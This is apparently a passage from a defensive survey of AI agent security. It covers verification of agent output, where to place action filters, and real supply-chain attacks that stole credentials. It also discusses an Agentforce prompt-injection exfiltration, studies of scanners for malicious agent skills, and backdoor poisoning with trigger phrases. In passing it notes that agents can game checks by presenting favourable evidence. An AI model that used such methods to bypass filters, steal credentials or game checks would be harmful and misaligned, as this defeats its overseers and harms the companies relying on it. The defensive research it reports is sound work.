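The match also catches problems other than misreadings. If only 38 cartons had arrived, the company would owe 4,066 euros, and the rule would reject even a correctly read invoice for 4,280. It would also stop an injected payment to a known supplier who is owed nothing, because there would be no matching order. If the system marks each order as paid, the agent can't pay the same invoice twice.

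A filter can apply this rule if it receives the order and the delivery record as inputs. The added protection comes from using records that the purchasing department and the warehouse made without the agent. If the agent also writes the purchase orders, it can copy 4,820 from the invoice into the order, and the two will match. The method doesn't cover rent or legal fees, which have no delivery record, although a contract may state the amount. It also doesn't catch the false account if the order has no account number or takes it from the same directory.

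### Running tests

Software developers can test an agent's work before anyone depends on it. The agent edits a separate copy of the code, the tests run there, and the developers can discard the change if it fails. Zhu and Cai consider coding unusually easy to verify for this reason, but point out that tests cover only part of what a program should do. If the agent writes its own tests, they may repeat any misunderstanding it has of the task.

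Computer networks allow similar checks. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes reversing an update because a service has become slow. Separate programs first check the change against company policy and conditions that must always hold, such as which machines can reach one another. The operator then applies the change to a small part of the system, with triggers that reverse it if something goes wrong. Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change the network.

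Tests can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues had a language model operate real design software, and their system accepted 49 changes, 18 of them to a metal bracket. For all 18, the design program recorded that the change had not preserved the bracket's mounting interface, but the connecting software ignored that field and always reported a match. A separate audit script then passed 17 of the 18 because it treated the distance a hole had moved as the hole's distance from the plate's edge. According to the records, one accepted bracket had a hole centred 120.5 mm along a plate about 120 mm long. When the researchers corrected the connecting software and replayed the records, their rules rejected all 18.

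### Checking a text claim by claim

Many agents produce reports and emails, for which there may be no single record to match. A claim checker divides the text into statements small enough to check:

1. It splits each sentence into separate claims and replaces words such as "it" with the names they stand for.
2. It sets aside greetings, opinions and other statements that evidence can't settle.
3. It searches for evidence on each remaining claim, in sources the agent didn't write.
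4. It judges whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.
5. It corrects or removes the contradicted claims and passes the open ones to a person.

Suppose the accounts agent drafts this note for the finance director: "We paid the supplier's invoice of 4,820 euros on 3 March. It covered 40 cartons of paper, which arrived on 20 February. The supplier has been our cheapest since 2024."

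| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The company paid the invoice on 3 March | The bank statement lists the payment on that date | Supported |
| The invoice was for 4,820 euros | The PDF gives the total as 4,280 euros | Contradicted |
| The invoice covered 40 cartons of paper | The PDF lists 40 cartons | Supported |
| All 40 cartons arrived on 20 February | The warehouse signed for 38 that day and two on 24 February | Contradicted |
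| The supplier has been the cheapest since 2024 | The company has rival suppliers' prices for 2026 only | Open |

Whether a checker catches the wrong amount depends on the evidence it uses. The bank statement also shows 4,820 euros, because that is what the agent paid. A checker that relied on the statement would take the result of the agent's mistake as confirmation that the amount was correct.

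The checker can make mistakes at every step, including when it splits the note into separate claims. If the note said the company paid late because the delivery was late, a checker might confirm both delays but never test whether one caused the other.

### Asking a person

A person can supply facts that no document contains. The employee who ordered the paper may know that the supplier agreed to a discount by phone. The agent's software should ask that employee directly to approve the payment, with the original invoice attached. If the employee sees only the agent's summary, "Pay 4,820 euros for the paper order", the approval adds little independent evidence, because the agent supplied the number.

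Zhu and Cai point out that people notice different errors depending on what they see and when. For example, someone who approves a general plan can't catch a wrong amount in a later call. Zhu and Cai write that if the agent asks for approval after making an irreversible payment, the exchange is "notification rather than control". A company can keep the number of questions manageable by asking people to review only the payments that fail an automatic match or have no records to match.

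### Limits that supporters accept

No single test can establish that an agent treated a customer fairly or chose an informative experiment. For such goals, Zhu and Cai recommend combining automatic checks of whatever can be measured with specialist tests, separate models or tools, and a person accountable for the remaining judgement. An employer using a hiring agent could confirm that every applicant received the same questions, but that would not show that the agent judged the answers fairly.

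An agent can also satisfy the check without achieving the goal. It might change the object under test, present only favourable evidence, or make a web page look right after editing the wrong account. Zhu and Cai advise fixing the goal, the system to inspect and the source of the measurements before the agent starts, wherever possible, which gives the agent less opportunity to choose its own evidence.

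Independent evidence may be unavailable when the agent needs it. Wang and colleagues' system holds a change when a required fact is missing. In one simulation, each of four required observations was missing 20% of the time, and the system held 55.5% of sound changes until the evidence returned. When each was missing 1% of the time, it held 5%. When the researchers set the system to count missing evidence as a pass, it let through 48 of 200 hazardous changes at the 20% rate.

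The checks also cover only the results someone has chosen to compare. In the stolen-credentials case, the invoice, order, delivery record and bank statement would all agree.

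## Can a filter contain a component that is already compromised?

The tampered PDF package copies the accounts agent's credentials without making a tool call or changing the payment, so a filter on tool calls cannot block the theft. People who favour filters and people who favour checking components draw different conclusions from this.

An O'Reilly article argues for filters using the example of a purchasing agent that tries to approve a $1.2 million invoice. The filter blocks the approval because the limit is $50,000, and it would do so whether the figure came from a planted instruction, a misreading or a tampered package.

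The opposing argument is that tampered code can act without first proposing an action for the filter to check. The O'Reilly article partly agrees, saying that a filter governs what an agent may reach but not what code does once it runs. Running code also needs a sandbox and limits on outbound connections.

How much harm remains possible depends on where the company puts the filter. Let *E* be everything the package could do from the agent's machine, *M* the effects that have to pass through the filter, and *A* the effects that the policy allows. If the package can't alter the filter, it can still do

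*(E ∖ M) ∪ (E ∩ M ∩ A)*

A compromised component can still take any action that bypasses the filter or that the filter permits. For example, suppose an accounts agent includes a compromised package and a filter checks the agent's tool calls. The package can steal credentials without making a tool call, and it can have the agent make a payment of 4,280 euros that the company doesn't owe, which the filter permits because the recipient is a known supplier. If the package can alter the filter, it can do anything it could do without one.

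### Four places to put the filter

| Where the filter runs | Effects of a malicious package that it can check | Whether the package could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's process | Tool calls that the agent's code passes to it | Yes, because code in the same process can replace the filter's functions or rules in memory |
| In a separate process on the same machine | Tool calls that the agent sends to it | Yes, if both run under the same user account. Otherwise the package needs administrator rights or a flaw in the operating system |
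| At the operating-system or network boundary | Files opened, programs started and connections made, but usually not the content of encrypted messages | Only with administrator rights or by escaping the sandbox. A firewall on another machine is harder to reach |
| On a remote gateway | The full content of requests sent through the gateway | Not directly, unless the package steals an administrator's password or the gateway loads the same package |

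*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes checks inside the agent's process as the most common approach and structurally the weakest. It considers them sufficient when an agent has a short, fixed list of actions, works within one organisation and never has to prove to an outsider what it did. Even then, this judgement assumes that the agent's components are not compromised.

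The agent's own software can also undermine a filter that runs inside it. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that run on a user's own computer, such as OpenClaw. Every part of these programs, including the permission check, has the same rights as the whole agent, so no barrier contains a fault in one part. The permission check also can't stop a new skill's setup script if the program runs the script before the check.

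Moving the filter to a separate process protects its memory, but a package can still open its own connection and bypass the filter. A boundary around the whole machine covers that connection but reveals little about its purpose. As Oswal and Cadeddu point out, a network rule that lets an agent reach the payments service doesn't restrict which payments the agent makes.

A remote gateway can check the payee and amount, then make the payment itself using a bank credential stored only on its own machine. This protects the company only if there is no other route to the bank, so a careful design also uses a network boundary to force payments through the gateway.

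### Credential theft when Python starts

On November 17, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI. The security companies StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket found and analysed them, and Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) quotes their findings.

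The malicious versions, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, installed a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the theft could begin even if a developer never loaded the toolkit. Both versions still relied on Microsoft's genuine core package, so the toolkit worked normally.

The malware collected passwords and access tokens from the credential files of common developer tools and from environment variables, which are settings that programs inherit when they start. It read the variables of up to 300 other running processes. It also requested new access tokens from cloud services, though StepSecurity cautioned that nobody had confirmed whether any service issued them. It then sent everything in a single request to webhook.site, a public service for receiving test messages. According to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*, the malware ran in a detached background process and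 labelled the upload as telemetry, the routine usage data that many programs send.

PyPI quarantined the first version after 31 minutes. The attacker uploaded the second two minutes later, and PyPI removed it after about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026). TechRadar puts malicious downloads at roughly 150, based on the package's average download rate. None of the companies' reports explain how the attacker gained the right to publish. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) reports that researchers suspect a compromised account. At the end of November, Microsoft still could not say when it would reopen the toolkit's source repository, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*.

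A filter inside the agent's process would have been useless here, because the malware started before the agent's software could load the filter. A filter in a separate process would have received no tool call to check. If that filter ran under the same user account as the malware, the malware could also have read any passwords in the filter's environment variables.

Controls at the machine's boundary could have blocked parts of the attack. A sandbox could have denied access to the credential files and the other processes, and a firewall that blocked unlisted destinations could have stopped the upload. The firewall alone might not have stopped the token requests. ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales* explains that on Azure the malware requested tokens from an internal service of the cloud platform, which a rule about internet traffic may not cover.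 But the stolen tokens would still have had to leave the machine. A remote gateway would have had no record of the theft unless the network forced all traffic through it.

Pinning would have prevented the theft for anyone who stayed on version 1.26.0, because their lockfile would have kept out both malicious versions until somebody updated it. IT-Administrator writes that lockfiles would not have helped, but that is true only for teams whose lockfile already named a malicious version.

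### A gateway compromised through a security scanner

LiteLLM is a gateway that applications use to send requests to many language models, so a company might reasonably put its filter there. In March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials.

The attack began in another project, Trivy, a widely used program that scans software for known weaknesses. Microsoft (2026) reports that on March 19 attackers put credential-stealing code into Trivy's official releases. They used access left over from an earlier incident that nobody had fully cleaned up. According to Akamai (2026), that access came from a token stolen three weeks before through a badly configured workflow.

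LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of its automatic build. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes what they believe happened next. LiteLLM hadn't pinned Trivy to a reviewed version, so the build loaded the compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The compromised scanner could read those passwords, and the attackers used them to publish their own releases.

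On March 24 at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI without going through LiteLLM's release process. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that both versions had malicious code in the file that runs the gateway, and that 1.82.8 also had a Python startup file. The code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers. It then encrypted them and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address that resembles the project's name but doesn't belong to the project.

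LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, but according to a security alert from NHS Digital (2026), PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 that day to check for damage, so a defender should use the longer period.

Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* (2026) attributes the discovery to luck. The malware had a bug that made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed, and engineers investigated the crashes.

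The day after the attack, Traefik Labs, which sells a competing gateway, published *When Every File is an Attack Vector* (2026). It argues that controls inside an agent's runtime fail when the runtime does, so companies should enforce their rules in separate infrastructure. The argument is right about the runtime, but LiteLLM was itself separate infrastructure. Running a gateway on another machine protects it from the agent's packages, but it can still be compromised through its own. A filter installed in one of the compromised gateways would have shared a process with the malware, which could have read the filter's passwords and rewritten its verdicts.

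The attack also counts against component verification, because the attackers got in through a tool for checking components. The scanner had access to publishing passwords it didn't need. Dholakia and Jaff have since pinned part of their build and plan to run security scans separately from publishing. Verification did protect customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made package of the gateway with everything it needs, because the image used pinned dependencies.

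### One email through identity, authorisation and logging

Oswal and Cadeddu of Aurite AI describe a system that checks an agent's identity, decides whether to allow each action and keeps a signed record. They trace how it handles a customer-support agent emailing a summary to a business partner. Suppose somebody had replaced one of the agent's packages with a compromised version the day before.

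1. When the agent starts, the platform issues a credential that expires within minutes. It bases this on facts it can observe, such as where the program runs and under which account. The compromised package runs in the same place under the same account, so the agent gets its usual credential.
2. The model decides to send an email and writes the recipient, subject and text.
3. The authorisation service compares the agent's identity and the email's details with the company's policy. It also checks that no operator has switched the agent off. The policy permits the email, so the service approves it.
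4. The system adds the decision to a signed log in which each entry contains a hash that binds it to the earlier entries. The entry is accurate.
5. Later, the customer exports the log and verifies it with an independent program. The signatures are valid and no entry is missing.

Oswal and Cadeddu point out that each of these steps runs as it would have with the original package. They describe the resulting log as an accurate account of "a compromised thing behaving legitimately". The compromised agent and an uncompromised one produce the same record, so the filter gives them the same verdict.

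The trace assumes that the compromised package does not change the email. If the package changed the recipient to somebody the policy excludes, the authorisation service would refuse the request. The package could also use the agent's credential to request other actions, but the service would approve only those the policy permits. The trace shows that these controls can't detect the compromise, but not how well they limit what the package does through them.

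Oswal and Cadeddu would close the gap by giving the authorisation service an up-to-date assessment of the agent's components. Their company has tools that analyse these components but hasn't connected them to the authorisation service. One reason is speed, since every action already waits for a network request, a policy decision and a write to storage. The assessment would also need regular updates, because a package can change between the check and the next action. Oswal and Cadeddu have run the rest of the system only in a few private trials and report no measured results.

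### Limiting damage without finding the cause

Supporters of containment reply that a company doesn't need to detect a malicious package if the package can't do much. After the agent-framework attack, Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that companies should install packages from their own store of approved versions, delete each build machine after its job, use credentials that expire within an hour, and block outbound connections to anything not on an approved list. He said a compromised package would then have "very little to steal and nowhere to send it".

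The store of approved versions is a form of component verification, so Paulsen's advice already combines the two views. The other measures work regardless of the cause.

An outbound allowlist would have blocked the uploads in both attacks if it required exact names and didn't include webhook.site. A rule that allowed any address containing "litellm" would have let the stolen credentials out. A blocked connection to an unknown address also gives the operator a reason to investigate.

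Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. In May 2026, an attacker used stolen Microsoft credentials to publish malicious packages on PyPI, and Microsoft apparently never replaced them. About a month later, the same credentials gave an attacker access to 73 of Microsoft's code repositories, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026). If the credentials had expired after an hour, they would have been useless by then. But an automated attacker may need only seconds, and the agent-framework malware tried to obtain new tokens as well as steal existing ones. Paulsen says that a build system that can request tokens is "itself a credential". Replacing stored passwords after a theft is therefore not enough if the malicious code is still running.

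Deleting the machine stops the malware and removes anything it installed to survive a restart. NHS Digital reports that the malware in the LiteLLM attack set itself up to survive restarts. But the next machine will also be infected if it installs the same version of the component. Disposable machines suit builds and short tasks better than an accounts agent that keeps months of records, because the company has to store those records elsewhere and they may be corrupted.

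These measures can also stop legitimate work. Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses every action when the authorisation service is unavailable, so a fault in that service stops every agent that depends on it. They think this is the right choice for a security control, but it means the service has to be as reliable as the most important agent it governs.

### An expired domain on the allowlist

A 2025 test of Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records, showed how an outbound allowlist can fail. O'Reilly recounts that researchers at the security company Noma put instructions in the description field of a public enquiry form. The text stayed in the customer database until an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry. The agent answered the employee's question and also followed the planted instructions, sending customer data to an outside server.

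Salesforce allowed the connection because the server's domain was on its list of trusted addresses. The domain's registration had expired, and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars.

This attack used prompt injection and no malicious package, but a package could have sent data to the same address. The allowlist recorded a domain name, and the domain's owner had changed. Checking the site's security certificate wouldn't have helped, because whoever owns a domain can get a valid certificate for it. npm's Trusted Publishing had the same kind of flaw, because an attacker could register an abandoned account name. A company can reduce the risk by removing addresses it no longer uses and monitoring when the rest expire.

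Even a carefully maintained allowlist can't separate a company's account on a shared service from an attacker's if it contains only the service's address. A coding agent may need GitHub, for example, where an attacker can also have an account, and a company's developers may use webhook.site for testing. Separating the accounts requires a gateway that reads the content of each request and has rules about accounts as well as addresses.

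Containment could work well for the accounts agent because it needs to connect to few destinations. Suppose its machine can reach only the model provider and a payment gateway, and the gateway holds the bank credential. The tampered PDF package then can't steal that credential. It can still send the gateway payment requests that the policy permits, though a three-way match would block those for goods nobody ordered. The package might also send invoices to an attacker's account with the same model provider.

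### An experiment that could settle the question

The reports on agent-framework and LiteLLM explain what the malware did, but they don't compare how it would have fared against different defences. Researchers could do this with one accounts agent, a simulated bank and decoy credentials. They would write harmless test packages, each of which imitates one thing a compromised component might do:

- send a decoy credential to an address that isn't on the allowlist;
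- send it through a service that is on the list;
- request a payment that the policy permits but the company doesn't owe;
- change the payee or amount in a payment the agent is already making;
- stop the filter or change its rules.

The researchers would run every package against each of the four placements. They would repeat the runs with and without outbound limits, short-lived credentials and disposable machines, and with and without checks on components before they load. Some packages should arrive as approved versions, since reviewers sometimes miss malicious code. A separate team that knows the defences should write others, because real attackers adapt.

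The main results would be how many decoy credentials leaked and still worked, how much money moved, whether the filter's rules changed, and how many ordinary tasks the agent completed. Every run should also include an action that the filter must block, because otherwise researchers could mistake a disconnected filter for one that had found nothing to block. Oswal and Cadeddu discovered that one of their own verification programs had reported itself ready for fifty days while verifying nothing.

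If losses stayed within what the policy permits even when the malicious package had passed every check, the result would support the claim that a filter can bound harm whatever its cause. Component checks would then matter mainly for harm the policy permits. If credentials regularly leaked through allowed services, or if the allowlist had to be so short that the agent couldn't do its job, the company would have to rely on keeping the package out. The researchers should repeat the experiment with a coding agent, which installs new packages and contacts many more services than an accounts agent, because containment might work for one and fail for the other.

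## Can inspection find a malicious component before it is used?

Before the accounts agent loads its PDF package, the company can read the code, scan it, or run it on a spare machine. Pinning, signatures and Metere's verification levels all depend on this inspection, because they preserve or endorse the reviewer's judgment but can't correct it.

People who trust inspection argue that an attack must be in the component, as code or instructions, and that the best scanners catch more than 90% of malicious skills in tests. Sceptics reply that the same lines can be harmless in one component and harmful in another, that attackers can run public scanners on their work before publishing it, and that a component can change after it passes. Most of the evidence concerns skills, which mix code with written instructions.

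### How many components are malicious

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, counted a skill as malicious only after observing what it did. They worked in four steps:

1. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community registries.
2. A program searched the skills for suspicious patterns, such as code that reads stored passwords, and a language model looked for manipulative instructions. Together they picked out 4,287 skills.
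3. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded its file changes and network traffic. In 762 cases they recorded something suspicious.
4. Two researchers examined the 762 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630 of the whole collection.

Of the 157 malicious skills, 110 downloaded and ran outside code, mostly to steal credentials. Another 16 tried to override the agent's instructions, and eight did both. One email skill told the agent to copy messages to the attacker without mentioning it. Another was a near-exact copy of a legitimate presentation skill, with three added lines that had the agent upload the user's files. A single publisher, who impersonated well-known brands, produced 85 of the 157, so the totals partly reflect one campaign.

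The true number is probably higher. Liu and colleagues never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and each trial lasted at most 60 seconds. When they rechecked a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% were attacks that the trials had missed, which suggests about 80 more among all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93.2% contained triggers that the trials had not activated. The trials give no evidence of what those triggers would do, though a dormant trigger does not prove malice.

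The registries removed all 157 skills, which supports the researchers' judgement. But the researchers' method has been hard to repeat. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, could retrieve only 57 of the skills, and the published version of the detection software recognised only six of those 57.

Other counts differ widely. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that the security company Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 (12%) on ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. But 335 of them used the same trick, a fake "prerequisite" that installs malware. Wang and colleagues searched seven registries and, by their own review, confirmed 400 malicious skills among 150,108 (0.27%). The platforms had not yet confirmed these findings. The share depends heavily on which registry researchers search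 and whether a large campaign is under way.

Scan results also depend on what is counted. Snyk, a security company, found at least one security flaw in 1,467 ClawHub skills, over a third of those it scanned, but its staff confirmed only 76 malicious payloads. Many of the flaws are careless mistakes, such as a password left in the code. Wang and colleagues cite the 1,467 as malicious payloads, which overstates the confirmed number about twentyfold.

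The security company Ox surveyed 542,207 components between July and October 2026, including npm and PyPI packages, MCP servers and skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 26% of the skills that Ox flagged contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and none ran code on installation or import. Of the flagged MCP servers, 22% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and 16% ran code on installation or import. These figures come from a vendor, and because they are shares of flagged components, they describe the kinds of attack, not how common attacks are. Similarly, 84.2% of the individual weaknesses in Liu and colleagues' confirmed skills were in the instruction file, where a scanner that reads only code would miss them.

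### Static scanning

A static scanner examines a component without running it. The simplest kind searches for suspicious text, such as a command that opens a password file. A more elaborate kind follows data through the program and flags code that, for example, reads a credential, encodes it and sends it to a web address.

In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a scanner that combines five such tests into one score, giving the most weight to this kind of data flow. They tried it on 266 malicious skills covering 16 types of attack, and had made most of these skills by inserting attacks into real ones. The scanner caught 62% of the skills. It did best on attacks that leave a recognisable structure, such as data theft, where it caught 93%. It caught only five of 12 prompt injections and none of the 11 skills that destroy the user's files.

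The destructive skills deleted folders with the same ordinary commands that a legitimate clean-up skill uses, so a scanner that blocks one kind of skill also blocks the other. The difference is whether the user wants the folder deleted, and the skill doesn't contain that information. Runtime filters have the same limit, but they inspect tool calls instead of components.

Even the false-alarm rate is uncertain. One evaluation of the scanner implies that it flagged about 5% of the 2,000 harmless skills, while the other implies about 1%. When Chen and colleagues ran it on the instruction files of 138,133 real skills, it flagged 2,414, and the highest-scoring ones were mostly legitimate security tools.

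### Review by a language model

A language model can compare what a skill does with what it claims to be for. Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLITE*, divide this work so that a small model on a company's own machine can do it:

1. Ordinary programs search every file for sensitive behaviour, such as network connections or attempts to bypass user approval.
2. The model reads the skill's description and lists the abilities its task should require.
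3. Another program attaches each finding to the code or text around it.
4. The model decides whether the task justifies the findings, alone and in combination.

Without the second step, the share of malicious skills caught on one benchmark fell from 96.1% to 29.2%. But the attacker writes the skill's description and can choose one that justifies the attack. Ou and colleagues found that most of their remaining errors were malicious skills whose behaviour seemed to fit the declared purpose.

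Wang and colleagues give an example of such a skill, presented as a tool for diagnosing connection problems. Its instructions tell the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle, its settings file copies the user's cloud credentials into the bundle, and a script uploads the bundle. Each step looks normal for a diagnostic tool, so a reviewer has to consider all three files together to detect the theft. Their system, MalSkills, builds a graph of how data moves between files and uses a language model to assess the result. On 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, it caught 92% of the malicious ones and flagged 5% of the harmless ones. Without this assessment, the false alarm rate rose to 49%.

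MalSkills' results also depend on the model it uses. With five models, it caught between 70% and 95% of the malicious skills and flagged between 5% and 24% of the harmless ones. A malicious skill may contain text meant to mislead the model that reviews it.

### Trial runs in a sandbox

In a trial run, the reviewer lets an agent use the component in a sandbox with decoy credentials. If a decoy leaves the machine, the reviewer has strong evidence of theft without having to guess what the code is for. A trial could catch the accounts agent's PDF package because the package steals credentials as soon as it starts.

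A trial in which nothing malicious happens is weaker evidence, because the component may be waiting for a particular date or request, or may have detected the sandbox. Malicious instructions also work only if the agent follows them, so a skill that fails to manipulate the reviewer's agent might still manipulate another model. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) had a language model create malicious skills and kept those whose attack they could confirm in a sandbox. They confirmed 94.5% of the skills with malicious code but only 75.8% of those with malicious instructions, even though failed skills could be revised and retested. The figure was 62.5% for instructions hidden in comments or invisible characters.

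### Detection rates and false alarms

Guo and colleagues tested 12 configurations of skill scanners on MalSkillBench, which contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. A registry choosing among them would face a steep trade-off. The table applies four of the results to a collection like Liu and colleagues', in which 157 of 98,380 skills were malicious.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Expected alarms in the collection | Malicious skills among the alarms |
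|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | About 23,200 | 154 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | About 15,400 | 136 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | About 2,060 | 45 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | About 130 | 34 |

The calculation behind the last two columns uses *p* for the share of malicious skills, *r* for the share of those that the scanner catches, and *f* for the share of harmless skills it flags:

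*share of alarms that are real = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)*

Because *p* is so small, even a good scanner raises more false alarms than real ones. With the Sentry scanner, reviewers would examine about 150 flagged skills for each malicious one. In practice, Liu and colleagues found that at most 1.1% of what purely static scanners flagged was malicious.

The table may overstate how often scanners raise false alarms. Guo and colleagues took their harmless skills from the most downloaded on ClawHub, and popular skills may do more things that look risky. When Wang and colleagues searched 150,108 skills with MalSkills, it flagged only 620, and the researchers judged 400 of those malicious. The 220 false alarms were about 0.15% of the collection, far below the 5% in the smaller test. Nobody knows how many malicious skills the search missed, so the scanner may also have raised few alarms because it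 missed more of them.

False alarms are a much smaller problem for a company than for a registry. If the accounts agent uses five skills, even the Sentry scanner would flag about one harmless skill on average, and an employee could read it. A registry with 100,000 skills would have too many flagged skills for its staff to read.

### Why scores from different test sets don't compare

Ou and colleagues ran the same scanners on three test sets. The first figure in each cell is the share of malicious skills caught, and the second is the share of harmless skills flagged.

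| Scanner | MalSkillBench | SkillTrustBench | Skills confirmed by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILLLITE | 86.9%, 5.1% | 96.1%, 5.0% | 73.7%, 4.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 91.1%, 23.0% | 90.2%, 23.7% | 87.3%, 16.7% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 90.7%, 46.0% | 95.0%, 43.6% | 81.5%, 26.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, static only | 25.7%, 12.0% | 71.3%, 13.8% | 7.2%, 4.4% |
| SkillWard | 60.7%, 0.8% | 82.1%, 0.5% | 7.1%, 0.3% |

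SkillWard caught four in five malicious skills on one test set and one in 14 on another. The mix of attacks in a test set explains much of this kind of variation. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, caught 21.6% of all the malicious skills in MalSkillBench but 87.9% of the 703 that came from real attacks. Most of those 703 installed known kinds of malware, and two accounts had published 81% of them. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the malware installers but only 9.1% of the real skills that stole credentials.

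The choice of harmless skills also affects the scores. Those in MalSkillBench had already passed ClawHub's security screening, which includes VirusTotal, according to Wang and colleagues. VirusTotal's very low false-alarm rate therefore partly results from how Guo and colleagues chose the skills.

A scanner's results also depend on the language model it uses. AI-Infra-Guard flagged 15.5% of MalSkillBench's harmless skills when Guo and colleagues ran it and 23.0% when Ou and colleagues ran it with a smaller model. Duplicate samples can also distort a score, because a scanner that recognises one copy recognises them all. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 malicious skills from ClawHub's history, but only 100 remained after they removed duplicates.

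Most scanners in these tests detect malicious code better than malicious instructions. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the code attacks in MalSkillBench and 74.8% of the instruction attacks. The Sentry scanner caught 97.6% of the instruction attacks, but its weakness is false alarms. Its detection rate conflicts with the paper's abstract, which says that the strongest scanner also "collapses" on instruction attacks.

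### When a clean scan expires

A scan covers what a component contains on the day of the scan. Let *f* be the component's files and *w(t)* whatever they load from the internet at time *t*. The reviewer can inspect *f* and *w(t₀)*, but the agent later runs

*f together with w(t₁)*

Whoever controls the web address can change *w* after the review. The hash of *f* stays the same, so pinning the files doesn't reveal the change.

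Downloading and running outside code was the most common technique Liu and colleagues found, accounting for a quarter of the weaknesses in their confirmed skills. Chen and colleagues' static scanner caught only eight of 29 skills that did this. A registry could ban the practice, but many harmless skills install helper programs the same way, and these skills caused many of MalSkills' false alarms.

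In other cases, the publisher changes the component itself. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. Zenity Labs, which investigated, counted 1.7 million downloads for one family of these skills. That count can include repeat installations and copies downloaded before the attackers added the code, so the number of victims may be much lower.

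Some components update without anyone deciding to accept a new version. According to a comparison by the security company Noma, summarised in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), skills are usually fixed files that a user updates by hand, but an MCP server set to "latest" downloads the newest version each time the agent loads it. Ox found that 67% of MCP servers ran on the publisher's machines, where customers can't examine the code.

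*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a harmless fake skill, built in June 2026 by AIR, a company that sells security for agents, got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents. The skill was harmless, so the scanners did not misjudge its contents, and the demonstration provides little evidence of how often they catch malicious skills. But a publisher who can reach thousands of agents with a harmless skill could later send them a harmful update.

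Ox reports that 82%, apparently of the MCP servers it flagged, were already malicious in the first version it observed. Comparing a new version with an older one would not have exposed these servers, which outnumbered those that became malicious through later changes.

### Packages that don't exist yet

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) measured how often language models invent package names, which attackers can then register, in 576,000 pieces of code generated with 16 models. At least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. When the researchers reran a sample of the prompts that had produced invented names ten times each, 43% of the names appeared every time. An attacker can therefore find names to register by asking a model the questions developers ask. These rates come from older models, so they don't show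 how often current agents make the mistake.

Skills can spread a package name that a model made up beyond the original conversation. The security company Aikido found at least two skills with instructions to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. The name sounds plausible, and nobody appeared to have reviewed the skills before publication.

A scanner may correctly judge a skill harmless when its install command names a package that doesn't exist, since the command will fail. If an attacker later registers that name, the same command runs the attacker's code, even though the skill hasn't changed. Checking that every package exists helps only until the attacker registers the name. An approved list of packages gives better protection, because an invented name wouldn't be on it.

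### Poisoned model weights

The accounts agent's language model is also a component, and the hardest one to inspect. A scanner can check the model file for executable code. But a backdoor learned in training exists only as a pattern across billions of numbers, which nobody can read as instructions.

An attacker may need to plant very little text to create a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes on data that included planted documents. About 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. The number was much the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, though the larger model had trained on over 20 times as much text, so an attacker doesn't have to control a fixed share of the training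 data. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach an agent to redirect payments.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the trigger. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about four years to try them all.

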